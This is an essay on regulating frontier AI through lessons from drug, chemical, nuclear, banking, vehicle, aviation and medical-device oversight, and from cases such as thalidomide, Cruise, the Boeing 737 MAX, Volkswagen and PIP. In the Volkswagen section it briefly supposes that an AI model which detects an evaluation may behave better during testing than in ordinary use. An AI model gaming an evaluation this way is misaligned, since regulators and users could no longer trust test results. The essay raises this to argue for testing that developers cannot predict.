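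The nerve damage made her wonder whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could harm an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but wouldn't do a study. In September 1961 it brought its own medical investigators to a meeting with the FDA. They criticised the agency until somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and nobody had the data to answer.

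On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. The news surprised Kelsey, because her objections had been theoretical and rested on Merrell's failure to show that the drug was safe. Merrell formally withdrew its application in March 1962. Worldwide, the drug injured more than 10,000 babies. Kelsey's power to demand information had let her block the drug, but only because she kept using it for over a year while the company pressed for approval.

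However, she had not kept the drug out of the country. When she asked which doctors had received it for research, Merrell named 30 or 40. It had supplied more than 1,000, and had told many of them that the drug would soon be on the market and that they didn't need to keep careful records. The FDA learned this only after the withdrawal. It eventually counted 17 affected American babies, some of whose mothers had taken these samples. The agency controlled sales, but the company was already distributing the drug as research. An AI developer could similarly give a model to its own staff or selected customers for months before what the law defines as a release.

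Congress responded with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which dealt with both weaknesses. A company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, and if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The company also had to prove that the drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA kept its power under the 1938 law to refuse an application if it had too little information to judge the drug's safety.

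Under the new law, officials could also inspect, copy and verify trial records. The government could make companies report animal tests before giving a drug to people, and could require each doctor in a trial to sign a promise not to pass the drug on. If an approved drug posed an "imminent hazard", the health secretary could suspend it immediately and hold a hearing afterwards, but couldn't delegate the decision to suspend it. Companies got protections, including hearings with deadlines and a right of appeal to a federal court.

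The U.S. Code bars the sale of a new drug without approval, but human trials require notification instead. A company sends the FDA its plan and may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, according to PolicyRisk, a regulatory reference site. The FDA can impose a hold if, for example, the trial would expose people to an unreasonable risk or the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* reports that when the agency wrote this procedure into its rules in the 1980s, several commenters supported it while others objected to the criteria.

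Under modern drug law, a company can test a drug on a few consenting, supervised people after a short wait unless the regulator objects, but it needs the regulator's approval before selling a drug that millions might take. An AI law could similarly require a short wait before a limited trial and explicit approval before wide release. The trial would have to be limited in practice, unlike Merrell's thalidomide trial.

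### Chemicals and mergers

The chemicals law of 1976 had the same weakness as the 1938 drug law. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The company also didn't have to run safety tests first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data.

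The EPA could demand tests, but it first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people would come into contact with it, which was difficult without tests. Its scientists often had to estimate toxicity from the behaviour of similar molecules. The law also gave companies a reason not to test, since a test that found a problem could lead to restrictions, while an untested chemical might pass.

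Since 2016, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act has required the EPA to make a finding about every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it commercially. If the agency finds that the chemical isn't likely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company can proceed. If it finds that the chemical does pose such a risk, or that there is too little information to tell, it must impose restrictions, which can include a ban until the company does more tests. If the EPA misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

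The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had usually missed the 90-day deadline since the change. Congress had given the agency much more to decide without making sure it had enough staff, so slow reviews now burdened the companies instead of the public.

Under merger law, companies that are slow to give regulators information prolong their own wait. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. Before the wait ends, the agency examining the deal can make a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then can't merge until 30 days after both have substantially complied.

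This turns Kelsey's improvised method into a formal power, but unlike her, the agency can extend the wait this way only once unless the companies agree or a court steps in. In recent years the agencies have made second requests in only about 2% of reported deals, so nearly all mergers go through after a short wait. An AI agency with few specialists could work the same way, passing most releases quickly and keeping its staff for the ones that raise concerns.

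But the merger agencies can't block a deal themselves. They have to persuade a federal court to do it, using what they learned from the second request. This requirement protects companies from an unreasonable official, and it probably works well when experts can explain the evidence to a judge. A judge might find it much harder to decide whether an unfamiliar pattern in an AI model's behaviour justified stopping its release.

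### Nuclear plants and banks

A power company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and to run it, through either separate construction and operating licences or a combined one. The applicant has to explain how the plant would behave in various accidents, and the agency checks the analysis. This control starts long before the plant sells any electricity, because an accident could happen as soon as the reactor starts.

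The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plants, also have unusually strong access rights. Under the agency's rules, an operator must give them the same immediate, unfettered access as regular plant employees. Staff must not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An inspector can therefore see how people work on an ordinary day, which a document prepared for the regulator might not show.

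Banks need a charter to open, but don't need separate permission for every new loan or account. Instead, examiners keep checking the whole company. Federal law normally requires a full on-site examination every year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition, and the largest banks have examiners present all year. At national banks, examiners can look into all the bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. If they find unsafe practices, the regulator can order the bank to stop.

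This would suit a company that changes its products constantly. It would also cover internal deployment, since examiners could ask what the company's systems were doing whether or not they were for sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate AI companies as entities relies on similar reasoning.

Even regulators with continuous access to a company can act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times the average for its peers. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems and had the legal authority to act, but they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough.

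### Cars that certify themselves and cars that need permits

Ordinary cars don't need government approval before sale in the United States. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, and may not do so if it has reason to know the certificate is false. The Code also bans the sale of vehicles that don't comply or lack a certificate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars on sale and order recalls.

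Self-certification works reasonably well when a standard is specific. A manufacturer can crash a car into a barrier and measure what happens, and NHTSA can buy the same model and repeat the test. The system is much weaker when no standard exists, and federal standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and seat belts rather than how well software drives. A frontier developer that certified its own model today would have the same problem because it would have to choose its own test.

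In California, a company can't deploy driverless cars on public roads until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved its application for a permit, under draft rules the department published. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the stages adopted in April. A company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and then applies to operate commercially. For ordinary cars, it has to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operations are safe. The department may ask outside experts to help review the safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

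The test miles can reveal frequent failures but provide little evidence about rare ones. If failures happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a car drives 50,000 miles without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it has fewer than about one per 17,000 miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models if the dangerous behaviour is rare, though testers can improve their odds of finding it by looking for situations that provoke it.

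Because no practical test would find every problem, California also relies on its power to suspend permits, which it used against Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

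The next day Cruise met state officials. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and the company didn't tell them what happened afterwards. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permission to operate commercially.

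The California DMV gave two reasons for suspending Cruise: the cars weren't safe, and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension took effect immediately, and requesting a hearing wouldn't pause it. The department also suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit but let it keep testing with a driver in the car, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*. Cruise could keep improving the technology without exposing the public to the same risk.

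Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA, even though it gave the agency the full video that afternoon. In a settlement, the company accepted responsibility for the charge and agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The fine was tiny for a company backed by General Motors, but losing its permits immediately stopped Cruise's driverless business in California. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year, though it also cited the cost and the competition.

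In this case, a company gave officials an incomplete account of an accident on a public street. A dangerous event inside an AI company's own servers might have no witnesses except its staff, so an agency would need the right to see original logs and talk to those staff.

In November 2026 California imposed a narrower restriction, banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had repeatedly entered construction zones there. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company had paused freeway rides in May because of this problem and reported more than a dozen incidents to federal regulators, but later resumed the service. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed construction area, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

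On 11 November the department banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that officials acted because earlier corrective measures hadn't worked, and that Waymo stressed that the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries. The cars can still use city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show they can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

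Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, and it makes a complete ban hard to justify, but the construction-zone problem is still unacceptable. The April rules let the department restrict where a fleet drives, how fast, in what weather and with how many cars. An AI agency could likewise order a developer to switch off one capability, such as a model's ability to run code on outside systems, while leaving the rest available. This would often be better than stopping the whole release.

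### What approval costs and what it prevents

The best-known estimate of the cost of an approval regime comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which compared the number of new drugs introduced after the 1962 amendments with the number expected from earlier market trends. American companies introduced about 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law for the drop and found little sign that it had kept many ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

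The drop was real, but Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of it. The number of new drugs had already started falling before 1962, and chemists may have used up some of the easier discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects causes common to both countries, American regulation roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar on top of that.

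That is still a large effect, and it may be an underestimate because Britain, the comparison country, also introduced drug reviews after thalidomide. But the estimate leaves much of the American decline to be explained by other causes.

Counting drugs also misses the law's effect on their quality. After 1962 the FDA reviewed whether drugs it had allowed under the older rules were effective. By 1984 it had evaluated 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Peltzman had argued that doctors and patients soon abandon useless drugs on their own. The review suggests that many such products had stayed on the market for years, although it doesn't measure how much money or health people lost by taking them.

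In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took no more than about 56,000. On these figures, faster review was clearly worthwhile, and much of the previous delay had come from a shortage of staff.

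Deadlines also seem to have led to safety problems. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines. Those drugs were more likely than others to need serious safety warnings or leave the market later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger analysis in 2012. Reviewers who are running out of time may approve a drug they would otherwise have questioned. Together, the two lines of research support hiring more reviewers rather than telling the same reviewers to work faster.

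The AI Now Institute, a research group that studied what AI policy could learn from the FDA, worries that the way the FDA is funded gives the industry leverage over it. The institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. For an AI agency, a general levy on all large developers would be safer than fees for reviewing particular models, because the agency's budget wouldn't depend on pleasing applicants.

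The right amount of caution also depends on what people could lose by waiting. The FDA's usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the best figure for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, would be roughly ten times as high, because these patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. The same reasoning supports a stricter standard where a mistake could harm many people who never chose to take the risk, as with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

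Nuclear power is the usual example of safety regulation that went too far. American reactors became much more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s as the rules multiplied, and critics argue that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated the industry almost out of existence. They can also point to NuScale, which more recently spent over $500 million preparing the application for approval of its first small reactor design.

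Regulation seems to explain only part of the increase, however. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020) that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety rules and partly because workers became much less productive. Inspections and redesigns that regulators demanded may have caused some of that lost productivity, so the two causes are hard to separate.

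South Korea also licensed its reactors, yet it built them more cheaply over time, largely by repeating similar designs. This suggests that how a country licenses and builds plants matters more than whether it requires a licence. But expensive licensing can also do harm that a regulator's accident statistics don't include. When a country builds fewer reactors and burns more coal instead, the air pollution kills people. An AI agency that blocked a useful medical system could also cause harm that its accident statistics would miss.

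None of these studies measures the disasters that licensing prevented, which is what legislators writing AI rules would most want to know. Thalidomide is persuasive partly because its use in Europe showed what would have happened if Kelsey had approved it. For most refused products, nobody learns what harm they would have caused.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell compare AI regulation with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They doubt that simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies and users shape what a model eventually does.

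There is no agreed standard for what makes a model safe. A drug trial can compare deaths or blood pressure in two groups of patients, and the 1962 law requires only that the drug be safe and effective under the conditions on its label. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory task, but they don't agree on how much help is too much, or how well the test predicts a real attack. An agency that had to approve models without such a standard might decide arbitrarily, or demand paperwork that didn't reduce the danger.

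This is a strong but not decisive reason for caution. Drug testing was poor in 1960 too, and Kelsey was shocked by the quality of the studies companies submitted. She thought the 1962 law helped improve them. The legal requirement gave companies a reason to pay for better science. *Certified Safe* (2024) takes a sensible middle position. It argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but sets out several steps that should come first.

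Frequent updates cause a more practical problem. A pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but a developer may change a model's training, instructions, tools or safeguards every few weeks. A full review of each change would be unworkable, but if regulators reviewed only the first version, a company could change almost everything afterwards.

The operator of a US nuclear plant may change it without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if the change doesn't raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally. Otherwise, the operator must apply for permission. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to the software in a medical device. An AI law could let a developer make routine updates but require a new review for, say, a large increase in capability or the removal of a safeguard. This would work only if someone could check the developer's judgement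 about which updates were routine.

Regulators have a harder time choosing tests for a general-purpose product. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, so using AI doesn't by itself rule out approval. But each of those devices has a stated medical purpose. A single frontier model might write a poem, advise a patient and search for weaknesses in a bank's computers, and no list of tests could cover everything people will try.

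Chemicals are a closer match to AI models, since one substance can also have many uses. A 2016 law makes the EPA consider a chemical's reasonably foreseeable uses as well as those the manufacturer intends. The agency can also require 90 days' notice before anyone starts a significant new use. A similar notice rule could work for AI when the new use is obvious, such as connecting a model to laboratory equipment, but it would do less about a customer who quietly found a dangerous use for an ordinary chatbot.

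AI can also cause harm before anyone sells it. AI Now points out that the FDA's power comes from controlling a clearly defined point, when a drug goes on the market, and asks what the equivalent would be for AI. If the market included every company that builds a system for its own use, Walmart would count as an AI company. But a check at the point of sale would miss a frontier developer that kept its most capable model for internal research.

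An agency could also require approval earlier, before a model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that developers might eventually need approval for very large training runs, based on a safety case like those for nuclear plants, and compares this to the permission companies need to launch rockets. The comparison is helpful, but engineers about to launch a rocket know much more about what it will do than developers about to train a model know about what it will be able to do. A regulator at that stage could judge the company's security and testing plans, but would still have to review the model itself after training.

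AI models are also harder to withdraw than self-driving cars. Cruise's cars stopped carrying passengers because the company controlled them and the police could see them. A developer can't recall a model whose weights it has published, so California's approach of allowing wide use and restricting it after an incident would fail when it was most needed. The case for approval before release is much stronger for models with published weights.

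American courts have also become less willing to defer to regulators. AI Now notes that for decades judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which made companies less likely to challenge the FDA. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, and it had already ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. A new AI agency therefore couldn't safely rely on a vague statute to address a new danger. Congress would have to state plainly that the agency could demand a model, test it and stop its release, and define those powers broadly enough that they still apply when the technology changes.

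## What happened when safety checks were delegated to private bodies

Even regulators that can refuse a product often leave much of the checking to others, usually because they have too few engineers. Official inquiries into several disasters have examined who chose the checkers, who paid them, what the agency learned and whether it could run its own tests. Proposals to license private verifiers for AI would have to specify the same things.

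### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. It used to appoint them individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a system fully in place by 2009, it instead authorises a company, which picks the staff.

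Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an inquiry by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing paid and supervised them, and its managers controlled most of their contact with the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw the representatives had about 45 people, 24 of them engineers.

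The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

The MAX was a new version of a 1960s design, with larger engines that changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

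In June 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They warned in the minutes that calling it a new function might lead to a "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to present it outside the company as an addition to an older system. A representative who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing told the committee that it had hidden nothing and had repeatedly described MCAS to regulators by name and as new.

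The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information. But an international panel that reviewed the certification found that separate groups had received the details in fragments, so it was hard for anyone at the agency to see what the system could do.

Other information never reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but didn't tell the FAA either. Much of this nondisclosure broke no rule, because the representatives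 had no duty to report such information.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents for the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). But some of the failure happened inside the FAA. Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, while the agency's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they didn't.

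Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS.

The FAA could have tested MCAS itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing. The international panel believed that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis and discovered that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is more worrying than a broken rule would be, because the FAA had the right to test MCAS but didn't know enough to see what needed testing.

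More FAA engineers would have helped only if their managers had listened to them. FAA managers had sided with Boeing over their own specialists on a rudder cable in the MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. Running its own tests didn't guarantee the FAA's independence either. Boeing improperly influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again, according to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee.

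Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the company representatives who do the work. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the agency must now approve each new representative a company picks. It can withdraw its approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, and the courts can't review that decision. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a representative's work faces a civil penalty. This addressed a problem at Boeing, where 39% of the representatives who answered an internal survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure.

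The law also tried to improve the information the agency gets. FAA safety advisers now have to communicate with the representatives throughout certification, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* lists new requirements to disclose safety-critical systems and more than $75 million over three years for the FAA to recruit and keep experts. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress also repealed parts of a 2018 law, passed less than three years earlier, that had told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

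Besides approving designs, the FAA is responsible for a final check on every finished plane. It had delegated these checks to Boeing, but took them back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors did the checks in alternating weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing do all the checks again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

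Comparing a delegated checker's results with the regulator's own is a sensible way to decide whether to trust the checker, and an AI agency could do the same with a private verifier by running some evaluations itself. But Boeing and the regulator checked different planes, so the comparison could only show that Boeing wasn't noticeably more lenient on average. They also had to check whether each plane matched an approved design, which is much easier than finding a dangerous flaw in a new design.

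### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A carmaker that wanted to sell a model in the European Union could apply to any member state's approval authority, and approval in one country was valid in all of them. The carmaker also chose and paid the technical service, a test laboratory that the authority had accredited. Laboratories measured exhaust emissions by driving the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

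Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, the software used signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure. It ran the full emission controls during the test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

In 2011 the European Commission's own scientists published measurements showing that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. But the Commission had no power to order a recall. It depended on national authorities to enforce the rules, and they had little incentive to pursue carmakers that employed many of their citizens. In 2017 a European Parliament inquiry criticised both the Commission and the national authorities for failing to act.

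The discovery came from the United States, where the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. They weren't looking for fraud. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

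California's air regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen to explain the discrepancy. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014 to fix them. California then tested some of the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after the two agencies said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Independent researchers had found the discrepancy, but getting an explanation took a regulator with the power to repeat the tests and withhold approval.

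The American agencies had been slow. The Environmental Protection Agency had its own laboratory, but it approved the cars for years because their software could recognise standard tests in a government laboratory too. A right to test is much more useful if the agency can vary the test without telling the company. The same is true of AI, since a model that can detect an evaluation may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

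The EU changed its law in 2018. Since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars already on the market, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Each member state must also test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before.

### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. From 2001 it filled most of the implants with a cheap, undeclared silicone gel. In 2012 a British government review found that PIP's implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

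European law required PIP to hire a "notified body", a private certifier that a government had designated, to check its quality system and the design of its implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants.

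The inspections were announced in advance, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV reviewed files that PIP had prepared for it, which described the approved gel. PIP's purchase records would have been more useful, because comparing them with its sales could have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel to fill the implants it sold and must have been using something else.

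After French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, the national medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the undeclared gel. It stopped sales within weeks. The regulator could have inspected all along, but the certificate gave it little reason to. Mas later went to prison for fraud.

TÜV argued that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too. The Court of Justice partly supported this argument, ruling that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent.

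Under EU rules that took effect in 2021, certifiers must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material the company bought matches the number of devices it made. These requirements specifically address what went wrong at PIP, and a similar check could help with AI. For example, an inspector could compare a developer's computing records with the training runs it had reported. But manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, and a minimum of one surprise visit every five years is low.

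### American stockbrokers

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to police their own members. William Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the late 1930s, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An exchange's member brokers chose its leaders and funded it. The SEC could inspect brokers' books and had some power over the exchanges' rules, but it usually let the exchanges take the lead.

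In the late 1960s, stock trading grew so fast that brokers couldn't keep up with the paperwork, and many lost track of which customers owned which securities. More than 100 firms failed or had to merge. The New York Stock Exchange had rules on how much capital a broker needed, but it often didn't enforce them against members in trouble, partly because closing one firm could frighten the customers of others. It also made its members charge fixed minimum commissions, which benefited brokers at investors' expense.

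Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975. Most new exchange rules now needed the SEC's approval, and the agency could change or delete existing rules and review a wider range of disciplinary decisions. Private bodies still did much of the daily inspection.

Even with these powers, the SEC could miss what a private body overlooked. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC investigated and reported in 1996 that the dealers' self-regulatory body, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to enforce its rules properly and had let dealers influence it too much. Outside researchers had noticed the problem first, as with Volkswagen, but the SEC was able to compel records and force changes.

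The Cato Institute commentary warns that if AI oversight copies FINRA, as Thomas and others propose, the public supervision that such a body legally needs can defeat its purpose. Each layer of approval and appeal makes the body slower and more like the federal agency it was supposed to improve on. A federal appeals court has already concluded that FINRA probably can't use a fast procedure to expel a broker before the SEC reviews the case.

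The commentary therefore proposes dividing the work. Several specialised private bodies could develop and run tests, while a federal agency would either make decisions to suspend a release or exclude a developer, or promptly review them before they took effect. The history supports this division, because the exchanges' main weakness was reluctance to punish their own members rather than lack of expertise.

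### Private checks that have worked

Nuclear operators in the United States set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. All of them belong to it and fund it through dues, so none can choose a more lenient inspector. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends about two weeks at each site and grades it. INPO discusses the grades privately with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, can see the reports, but the public can't.

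Joseph Rees, a political scientist, argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear plant operators take the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, seriously because a bad accident at one plant would threaten the whole industry. He also argues that INPO's influence depends on the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure wasn't enough until the NRC intervened. INPO had complained about poor management for years without getting it fixed. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and senior executives left.

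American reactors became more reliable, going from an average of about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year each in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO, the industry's own safety body, probably deserves some of the credit, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. But both INPO and the NRC's resident inspectors missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

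Shipping is a harder test of delegation because shipowners shop around among the private bodies that inspect their ships. These bodies, called classification societies, set technical standards for ships and survey them, and the owner chooses and pays the society. Many governments also let the societies carry out legally required safety surveys. In December 1999 the *Erika*, an ageing tanker that an Italian society had certified, broke in two off Brittany and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. French courts later held the society partly responsible.

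The countries whose ports a ship visits don't have to trust its certificate. Under an agreement that European maritime authorities made in 1982, officials board foreign ships and can detain dangerous ones. They also publish how often they detain ships certified by each private classification society, and inspect ships more often if the society that certified them has a bad record. An owner who picks a lenient society therefore gets more government inspections. An AI agency could likewise inspect developers more often if they choose a lenient verifier, which would give them less reason to look for one.

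According to the insurer Allianz, the world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and has recently lost about 30 a year. Better navigation and weather forecasts must explain some of this decline, so the inspectors don't deserve all the credit.

Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company that Weil discusses, also has public authority behind it. American workplace rules require employers to use certified versions of many electrical products. The federal workplace-safety agency decides which laboratories may certify them and audits those laboratories. Underwriters Laboratories' own inspectors visit factories without warning. If a dangerous product still reaches consumers, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can test it and seek a recall.

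| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | What reached the agency | Could the agency test for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | Fragments about MCAS, but not the worst simulator result | Yes, but it didn't know what to test |
| Volkswagen in Europe | Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Results of a predictable laboratory test | National authorities could; the Commission couldn't enforce its findings |
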